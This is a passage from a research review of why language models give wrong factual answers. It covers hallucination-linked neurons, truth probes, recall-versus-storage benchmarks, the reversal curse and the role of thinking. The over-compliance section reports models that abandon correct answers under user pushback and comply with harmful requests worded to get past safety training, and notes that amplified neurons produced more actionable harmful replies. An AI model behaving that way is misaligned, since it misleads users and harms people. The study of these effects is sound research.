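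The researchers tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, Natural Questions, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about invented things, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". Half of the responses in each test were errors, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent. The figures in brackets are the accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

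| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
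| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

A classifier trained only on trivia also worked on biomedical questions in all six models, which is good evidence that some errors in the two fields share an internal sign. The results on invented entities are harder to interpret. No answer about a nonexistent medicine can be right, so the correct responses were presumably refusals, which are worded quite differently from answers. In Mistral 7B, even random neurons separated the two kinds of response 81% of the time.

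Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons beat random neurons in every model and test, but Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. Its classifier was right on only 43.1% of responses about invented entities, compared with 50.6% for random neurons. A badly placed cut-off alone can't explain a score below 50%, so the classifier must have flagged correct responses more often than errors. With so few neurons, this could be an accident of which ones were selected, and Llama 3.3 70B didn't have the problem. But pure fabrication is the clearest kind of error, and a marker of every error should have detected it. The averages in the other columns could also include kinds of error that the classifiers detect poorly, since Cheang and colleagues' probes did poorly on associated errors.

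### The over-compliance hypothesis

Gao and colleagues suggest that H-Neurons are active in such different errors because they encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user seems to want one. If so, changing the neurons should also affect other kinds of compliance. The researchers multiplied the activation of each H-Neuron by a factor between 0, which switches it off, and 3. They then measured how often the model

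- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers,
- followed false information placed in the prompt,
- abandoned a correct answer after the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?",
- complied with a harmful request worded to get past its safety training.

All four rates generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some rates dipped along the way, and in Gemma 3 4B the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell.

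The paper compares H-Neurons with random neurons for detection but describes no such comparison for scaling. Hugo Nguyen's informal replication on Gemma 3 4B, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, added that comparison. According to Nguyen's project log, *Progress*, the model followed false information in the prompt 64.2% of the time with the neurons turned off and 70.5% with their strength tripled. Scaling random neurons instead left the rate at about 66%. 86% of the responses never changed at any strength, so the effect came from a minority of the questions.

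Amplifying the neurons raised compliance with harmful requests by 6.2 points when replies were limited to 256 tokens. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Nguyen found that the short limit had cut off many replies during an opening disclaimer, before the harmful part, and that amplifying the neurons shortened these disclaimers. It also raised the share of harmful replies that were highly actionable from 3.8% to 14.0%.

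So the neurons seem to influence compliance, at least in Gemma. But none of Gao and colleagues' four tests measures how often a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* counted wrong answers in three models. Switching off neurons chosen by the same method made no clear difference, and tripling their activity changed the error rate by less than half a percentage point. The neurons could therefore predict errors and promote compliance even if compliance doesn't cause the errors.

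If over-compliance causes factual errors, ordinary errors should also resemble sycophantic ones to some degree. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on other kinds of falsehood had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers in the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred better in base models, which suggests that post-training makes the two signals more distinct. These results are evidence against treating sycophancy and factual error as one phenomenon, though they are not decisive, because a probe for truth may miss a signal for compliance.

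To test the claim about pretraining, Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the chat models to the corresponding base models without retraining them. The classifiers still ranked errors above correct answers in all six base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for both Mistral models. Instruction tuning had also changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. The signal evidently exists before instruction tuning, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors begin in pretraining. But over-compliance is an odd description of a base model, which has had no training to please users. Gao and colleagues answer that next-token prediction already rewards fluent text whether or not it is true. A simpler possibility is that the neurons respond to subjects the model has learned little about, which would also produce a signal in the base model.

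### Why L1 selection can pick the wrong neurons

Suppose that two neurons, A and B, always have the same activity, and that a total weight of 2 gives the best predictions. The classifier can put all the weight on A, all of it on B, or 1 on each. The predictions are the same in every case, and so is the L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. Now suppose that B's activity is 5% larger than A's because of some quirk in the sample of questions. A weight of about 1.90 on B alone then gives the same predictions with a smaller penalty than any combination that includes A, so the classifier gives A a weight of zero. With a different sample, B could get the zero instead. In either case, both neurons carry the same information, and the weights don't show which one affects the model's answer.

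An L2 penalty instead adds up squared weights. A weight of 2 on one neuron gives a penalty of $4\lambda$ and a weight of 1 on each gives $2\lambda$, so the classifier splits the weight between them. If B were 5% more active than A, the weights would be about 0.95 for A and 1.00 for B. Comparing the neurons that L1 and L2 rank highest is therefore one way to check whether a selection is arbitrary.

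Cavus, Sabu and colleagues made this comparison and four others in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search for H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B separately for each of three datasets and found 22 in total. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them.

| Diagnostic | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|
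| Correlation with neurons that L1 didn't select | above 0.7 for 19 of the 22 |
| Overlap when the training data are resampled | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Share of L1's choices that L2 also ranks highly | 0% to 25% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA with H-Neurons switched off | 47.2%, down from 49.6% (48.2% with random neurons off) |
| Overlap between TriviaQA and BioASQ | 0.286 |
| Overlap between TriviaQA and Natural Questions | 0.077 |
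| Overlap between BioASQ and Natural Questions | 0 |

Nearly all the selected neurons had close substitutes that the classifier left out. Nguyen saw the same thing in the replication, where the neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the classifier under a weaker penalty.

Of these results, the causal test fits least well with the idea that H-Neurons produce errors. Switching them off lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and doubling their activity also lowered it slightly, to 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues take the 2.4-point drop as confirmation of a causal effect because it is statistically significant. But the significance test compares the altered model with the normal one, and switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 points. Only 1.0 point of the drop is therefore specific to H-Neurons, and switching off neurons that cause errors should have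 raised accuracy.

The low overlap between datasets is weak evidence for several mechanisms. If L1 selects arbitrarily among substitutes, two searches can return different neurons even when the underlying signal is the same. Resampling the questions from a single dataset reduced the overlap to between 0.45 and 0.69. The overlap of 0.286 between datasets is lower, but it hardly shows a separate mechanism, and it's far above what chance would produce among 348,160 neurons.

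The detectors transferred between datasets better than the lists of neurons did. The detector trained on Natural Questions had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the two datasets shared no H-Neurons. The one trained on TriviaQA reached 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on Natural Questions. The one trained on BioASQ did worse on the other two datasets, with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.65, and its cut-off was no better than chance there, with a balanced accuracy of 50%. The three datasets therefore share some predictive information, but a detector may need a new cut-off for each.

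### A shared predictor need not be a shared cause

A neuron that responds to rare names would flag errors both on facts the model never learned and on facts it learned but can't recall, but switching the neuron off would fix neither kind of error.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect errors on medical questions, using neurons in three medical models and in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Selected neurons did better than random ones only in groups of fewer than about 50, and the difference had disappeared by about 300. With 500 random neurons from the best layer, probes did almost as well as with the best selection. The researchers conclude that information about errors is spread widely through the layer.

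Some of that information may concern the dataset and have little to do with errors. The study pooled questions from four sets that differed greatly in difficulty. Meditron, a medical model, got 74% of the questions wrong in a set of American medical licensing questions and only 5% in a set of automatically generated ones. Based on the study's error counts, a detector given only each question's source set would have an AUROC of about 0.77 for Meditron, compared with 0.80 for the probe. For PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, the figures are 0.76 for the detector and 0.77 for the probe. Within each of the two sets of exam questions, Meditron's probe reached only 0.61 and 0.58. Llama's probe was clearly detecting more than the dataset, because it reached 0.86 and the same calculation gives 0.67 for the dataset alone.

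Vankadaru and colleagues also tried to correct errors by steering the neurons that predicted them. This had about the same effect as steering random neurons, with no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the sets contained too few errors for a fair test, and the researchers steered only one layer at a time, so a broader intervention might still work.

Sparse autoencoders have produced a similar claim to H-Neurons. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, attribute errors in Gemma 2 9B mainly to a small set of features, and train one detector on 100 of the 131,072 available. They rank each feature by

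$$C_i = s_i \, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's activity, $d_i$ is its direction in the hidden state, and the two $u$ vectors convert hidden states into scores for the wrong and correct tokens. A high value means that the feature raises the wrong token's score relative to the correct one's. This is closer to a cause than a correlation is, since it follows the feature's direct effect on the output. But whenever a model prefers a wrong token, something must have raised its score, whatever went wrong earlier. A search for such features will find some for every error, including errors that begin in quite different ways.

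### Do error detectors transfer between tasks?

Researchers have also looked for a common signal in whole hidden states, which avoids the problem of choosing neurons. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) searched for a single boundary between true and false that would hold across many datasets. It warned that a probe trained on only one or a few datasets may learn their accidental features. Orgad, Toker and colleagues concluded instead, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), that models have several distinct signals of truth.

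Orgad and colleagues trained probes to detect errors on ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, and tested each probe on the other datasets. Most did better than chance, but the probabilities of the answer's tokens usually predicted errors just as well. Probes transferred best between tasks that need a similar skill, such as answering questions from parametric knowledge. The study is good evidence that a mistake in arithmetic and a wrong birthplace have different internal signs, but much weaker evidence that factual errors differ among themselves.

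In the same study, probes detected some kinds of error much better than others, even within one dataset. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of response. AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it usually repeated one wrong answer.

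In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found a similar grouping in three newer models. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not to biology or mathematics. The probes' directions were mostly close to perpendicular, and sparse probes for different tasks used almost entirely different entries of the hidden state. Combining the directions from six tasks didn't recover the direction for the seventh.

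The geometry of the probes is weaker evidence than it may seem. Azizian and colleagues used an L1 penalty for their sparse probes, so some of the differences between them could be arbitrary. Ordinary angles between probes can also mislead, because hidden states vary mainly along a few directions and a probe's weights along the others are largely noise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrected for this by giving more weight to directions along which the data vary more. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure.

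The failure on biology also conflicts with the H-Neuron studies, in which detectors trained on trivia worked on BioASQ. Azizian and colleagues read the last layer at the end of the response, while Gao and colleagues used neurons from every layer at the answer itself. The studies also used different models, which may matter too, since Kazei's probes for correctness transferred between question sets in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma.

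Whether a probe works on new kinds of statements depends on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. Probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost all the original statements correctly and almost all the negated ones incorrectly, but probes from the middle layers worked on both. A researcher who tested only an early layer might have concluded that the model has no common signal for the two.

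Results are also mixed when probes trained on prepared statements are applied to a model's own answers, as they would be in a practical detector. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements worked well on question answering, but only in more capable models. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues built more realistic test sets from two models' own output and found that generalising to them remained difficult.

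*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, the largest test of transfer for H-Neurons, trained detectors in six domains and five models. AUROC averaged 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains, and the paper concludes that hallucination has no universal neural signature. The results bear less directly on factual errors than this conclusion suggests, because the domains include the sentiment of financial news, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code, none of which requires a model to recall a fact. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. The paper attributes this to similar reasoning, but both were multiple-choice tests, so the detectors may have relied on the format.

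Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood at once detect all of them, so at least some models contain a general signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses this signal by steering the model on SimpleQA questions. It compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. Steering along the general direction, which was the better detector across domains, slightly reduced it.

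## Behavioural tests of facts that are stored but not recalled

Probes and steering need access to a model's weights, which companies rarely give for their best models. A behavioural test needs only the model's answers, because it checks whether a model that gets a question wrong can reproduce the same fact in another setting. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ran a very large test like this on 13 models from Google and OpenAI. By their count, most of the Wikipedia facts that the best models get wrong are stored but not recalled, though the count depends a good deal on how they define "stored" and "recalled".

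### Ten questions about every fact

Their opening example is the Boardwalk, the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. A model may correctly answer where Oasis first played, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An ordinary benchmark would ask only one of these questions and mark the model right or wrong.

Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. Two questions test encoding by giving the model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and having it either continue the text or answer a question about it. Four more test recall without this text. Two of these are direct questions, which ask for whatever the page mentions second (here, the Boardwalk), and two are reverse questions, which ask for whatever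 it mentions first (Oasis). In each pair, one question copies the page's wording and the other sounds more natural. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

The researchers sampled eight answers to each question $q$ and had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade them. A question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A model passes the question if the grade is above 0.5. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers always tested encoding without thinking (text or hidden tokens that a model generates before its final answer), so that the model couldn't work the fact out from other facts. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking.

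These definitions sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models.

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
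| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could not recall 26% of all facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 could not recall 34%. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Recall failures account for 87% of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro did not know even with thinking, and 75% for GPT-5. The share is only 13% for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, which had not encoded most of the facts it did not know.

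Calderon and colleagues' table of results for the Gemma models suggests that larger models do get better at recalling what they store. Direct recall rose from about 6% of encoded facts in the 1B model to 47% in the 27B model. They conclude, however, that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily get better at recalling it. Recall failures did rise with size, from 13% of all facts to 32%, but the 1B model had encoded only 14% of the facts, so its failures couldn't exceed that share.

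All these figures are for facts that were almost certainly in the training data, since developers use Wikipedia heavily. A benchmark built from Wikipedia can't measure how many errors come from facts missing from the training data, which Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers, so "recall is the bottleneck" is a finding about well-documented facts.

### How the definitions widen the gap

A model gets two chances to show that it has encoded a fact, and it needs only one. To show that it knows the fact, it has to succeed four times out of four. Imagine a model that passes every question independently with a probability of 0.9, with or without the passage. Then

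$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99, \qquad P(\text{known}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

This model has no particular difficulty with recall, because all six questions are equally hard for it. Yet a third of its facts would appear to be encoded but not known. The real results are similar, at 98% and 72% for Gemini 3 Pro and 95% and 62% for GPT-5.

Answers to questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the separate results for direct and reverse questions are a better guide. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions on 82.9%, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. It therefore passed only the direct pair on about 18%, only the reverse pair on about 9%, and neither pair on about 8%.

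| Questions GPT-5 passed without thinking | Share of encoded facts |
|---|---|
| All four | 65% |
| Both direct questions, but not both reverse ones | 18% |
| Both reverse questions, but not both direct ones | 9% |
| Neither pair | 8% |

GPT-5 reliably gave about half of the 35% of facts it encoded but didn't know when asked in the direction in which Wikipedia states them. If "known" required only these direct questions, the share not known would fall from 35% to 17%. A fact would still count as unknown if the model failed just one of two wordings, so the failure rate on a single direct question must be between about 9% and 17%, depending on how often the model fails both wordings. That is well below 35%, but still substantial for facts the model can produce in context.

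The same arithmetic could also explain why rare and popular facts differ much more in recall than in encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, a gap of 5 points. Its direct recall of encoded facts was 84.6% for the popular group and 63.3% for the rare one, a gap of 21 points. These definitions would produce a small encoding gap and a large recall gap even if rare facts were simply a little harder on every question, whereas Calderon and colleagues infer that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to reach. If the imaginary model passed 96% of questions about popular facts and 89% of questions about rare ones, it would count as knowing 85% and 63% of them, almost exactly the observed recall rates, while its encoding rates would differ by just 1 point.

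The researchers also changed the pass mark, to as high as 0.99, and the main patterns held. Changing the pass mark doesn't address the problem, because a model still needs one success for encoding and four for knowledge. They found no significant difference in pass rates between the two styles of wording in 104 statistical tests. Those tests compare overall rates, so they could miss facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in the other, the kind of error Kim and colleagues' rewording test is meant to detect.

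Strict grading can also create apparent recall failures. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and apparently got wrong afterwards. In 77% of cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the answers. Calderon and colleagues largely avoid this problem by having a model grade the meaning of each answer. A second grading model, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98% of a sample.

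### Does the passage help recall or give the answer away?

A different weakness of the encoding questions is that their 100 words of context might let a model guess the answer. One WikiProfile passage about the Scottish band Love and Money names the singer, drummer and keyboardist, says they came from the group Friends Again, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The three names, which the direct question omits, could help a model recall Paterson, but they could also help it guess from what it has learned about Glasgow musicians.

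Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro select answers that the passage narrowed to a single possibility without making it obvious, and further checks then rejected almost two thirds of the candidates. Gemma 3 1B saw the same passages as the other models but passed an encoding test on only 14% of facts, which suggests that the answers could rarely be guessed from the passage alone. A larger model could still make better use of the clues. Running the same tests on pages about events that happened after a model's training ended would show how much it can guess.

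Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint but faced the same problem. They gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, depending on the model. Some of these corrections must be guesses, since anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might say Paris without knowing the answer.

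To separate guessing from recall, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and the first token of the other's. They matched the two tokens for how probable the model had found them, and used only questions where the correct token wasn't among the model's leading candidates. If the correct token helped only by supplying information, the model should continue both tokens with equal confidence. The four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the models have some information about the right answer to these questions, but it is often weak. In most cases, Llama 3.1 8B also continued its own preferred wrong token more confidently than the correct one, so it couldn't have used its confidence to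 find the answer unaided.

The errors that a hint corrects overlap with those that step-by-step reasoning corrects. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, it reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the first-token hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The difference suggests that both methods help the model recall some of the same stored facts, though it could also arise if both work better on easier questions.

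### Reverse questions and the reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had already described the difficulty with reverse questions. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, a fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce the matching name than a random name, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

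The usual explanation for the reversal curse is the training objective. Learning to predict the next token in "A is B" trains a model to produce B after seeing A, but *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that nothing in the sentence directly trains it to produce A after seeing B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested whether models instead fail to understand that relations such as "parent of" and "child of" are inverses. The models did understand this, and training on both orders largely removed the reversal failures.

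Calderon and colleagues think the reversal curse is a failure of recall. On multiple-choice questions, nine of their 13 models did better in the reverse direction than in the direct one, and the other four did about equally well in both. The models could recognise "Oasis" as the answer even when they couldn't produce it. The researchers infer that the models have learned the link in both directions.

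The inference is doubtful, because a multiple-choice question contains the answer. A model that has learned only the link from "Oasis" to "the Boardwalk" can use it when "Oasis" appears among the options. It needs a link in the opposite direction to produce "Oasis" from "the Boardwalk". A model with only a one-way link would therefore recognise the answer well but produce it poorly.

Recognition may also require less learning than production. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models could tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, production collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. After the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted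 both the old and new answers as correct. Passing a recognition test can therefore mean that a model has only partly learned a fact or has partly forgotten it.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined how models store a fact and its reverse. Models given ordinary next-token training on one direction almost never answered correctly in the other. Training models to fill in hidden parts of a sentence worked much better, and a Gemma model trained this way got 45% of the reversed celebrity facts right. When the researchers changed this training so that the model never had to predict the first-named entity, reverse accuracy fell to zero. Even in models that succeeded, the internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the difference between those two states from the difference between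 the states for a fact and some other fact. The simplest reading is that the models stored two separate entries, though the classifier would have missed a more complicated connection.

If large models store facts this way, many reverse failures are closer to missing knowledge than to failed recall. Calderon and colleagues' definition still counts them as recall failures, because the model can complete the sentence in its original order. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since a missing reverse link calls for training text in the other order. GPT-5's 74% on reverse questions doesn't settle whether large models store facts this way, because its training text must state many Wikipedia facts in both orders. The experiments with invented facts ruled this out by design.

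### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. For GPT-5, the profiles imply rates of 64% and 17%. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly gives access to stored facts. But the comparison favours encoded facts. For most of the encoded facts that GPT-5 didn't know, it had failed questions in only one direction, so thinking often had to correct its answers to just one kind of question. The model will usually have failed more of the recall questions about a fact it couldn't complete even when given the passage.

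They also report that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11. But the model had less room to improve on popular facts, and thinking recovered about 73% of the popular facts it had been missing, compared with 55% of the rare ones. In GPT-5, thinking recovered about 70% of the missing facts on both direct and reverse questions, which shrank the gap between them from 9 points to 2. On a reverse question, thinking may let a model list candidate bands and check where each one first played, which would work even if the reverse link is missing.

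Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made answers more consistently correct in models trained to think. They therefore rule out the explanation that thinking helps these models only by varying their answers, which would make a lucky correct answer more likely. In the larger Gemma models, which had no such training, a prompt to reason step by step produced more occasional successes but fewer reliable ones.

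Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why thinking helps models answer questions. They used three models whose thinking they could switch on and off, and asked each question up to 100 times. Thinking increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once, in some cases nearly doubling it. It helped no more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones, which suggests that the gain doesn't come from breaking a question into parts.

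Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Real thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler gave most of this single-attempt gain. A single "Let me think." helped less, and on SimpleQA-Verified accuracy began to fall once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, correctly, with either real thinking or long filler. The real thinking contained only a restatement of the question and a plan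 to search.

The content of thinking matters too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking switched off. This helped considerably more than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain over many attempts. They call the effect factual priming. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named Jitari Malla without thinking, but with thinking it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list without the tenth king, but named the seventh when given filler. This example tests more than recall, because the model can also use the list of nine kings to work out whom to exclude and where in the sequence to look.

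Models can learn to use thinking better to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models recalled more facts when prompted to think step by step, while the same instruction didn't significantly improve their mathematics. Reinforcement learning on TriviaQA raised performance by 9.9% on TriviaQA and 4.2% on Natural Questions, but only 0.6% on SimpleQA. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that prompts describing how to search through related items narrowed the gap between ordinary and reasoning models, which suggests that the ordinary models had already stored much of what they seemed to lack.

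### When thinking adds errors

The facts a model recalls while thinking can be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a version of Gemini that could search the web. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71% of the time when all the recalled facts were true and 32% when at least one was false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the figures were 41% and 26%.

Hard questions could explain much of this, since they should produce both more false steps and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false steps against the success rate without them, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other. They took a slope below 1 as a sign that false steps reduce success. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because random error in the rates on the horizontal axis also lowers the slope of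 a fitted line, and some of those rates came from as few as ten attempts.

Choosing only attempts with true intermediate facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is less useful as a practical fix, because a system that can search the web to check every step could look up the answer instead. It is more useful for training, where developers could reward true intermediate statements.

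### Knowledge that shows in hidden states but not in answers

Some facts may not surface however often a model tries. In an earlier study, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. Their score is

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

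$K$ is computed once from signals visible in the model's output, such as the probability of each answer, and once from a probe on its hidden states. If the probe gives the higher score, the difference is called hidden knowledge.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. In 1,000 attempts, the model never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset.

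Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output signal, ranging from 14% higher in Llama 3 8B to 57% higher in Gemma. On 9% of questions (7.2% under stricter conditions), the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

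In some of the 9% of cases, the probe may have detected something other than the fact. The researchers added the right answer by hand, so it was always a real person or company, while some of the wrong answers may have been names that the model invented. A probe that scored real names higher would do well without detecting the fact itself. Adding real but wrong names that the model also never generates would test this. The study covered only four relations, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

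*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) disputes the word "hidden". It traced the correct verdict from the hidden state to the reply in models that had to choose between answer labels, and found that the verdict was lost only at the last step. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a probe scored 0.964 and the difference between the labels' output scores did nearly as well, at 0.887, but the model chose the right label only half the time. The information had reached the output, and a built-in preference among labels could explain the failure. Choosing a label is a different task from producing a name out of thousands of possibilities, so this doesn't refute the earlier study, but it shows that a probe can outperform the model's answers for a fairly trivial reason.

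Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a different paper from Sok and colleagues' with the same main title, also place the failure late. For the first token of each answer they measured

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

where the two terms are the final scores of the right token and its strongest competitor. In a substantial fraction of errors, they could decode the right token from the middle layers, yet $M$ was negative and the rival won. Raising the model's support for the right token to the level typical of its correct answers made that token win in most failures, in most of the models. Since the researchers had to supply the right answer to do this, the result shows how close the contest was but not that the model could have won it unaided. Most of the full answers were still wrong afterwards.

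Ruscio and Thompson warn that different recognition tests give different results about which facts a model has available, so any estimate of how many errors are recall failures depends on the test. Their most direct evidence avoids part of this problem by comparing the same model's answers under different prompt layouts. For some facts, one layout produced the right answer and another didn't. Copying late activations from the successful run into the failing one carried over support for the right answer.

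## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

*HACK* measures how often harmless changes to a prompt make a model answer incorrectly when it seems to know the fact well. When asked for the national animal of Greenland, Llama 3.1 8B consistently answered "polar bear". When the prompt opened with an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox".

Missing knowledge can't explain this error, because the model answers the plain question correctly. The error also differs from most recall failures because it appears only when the context changes.

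### How common these errors are

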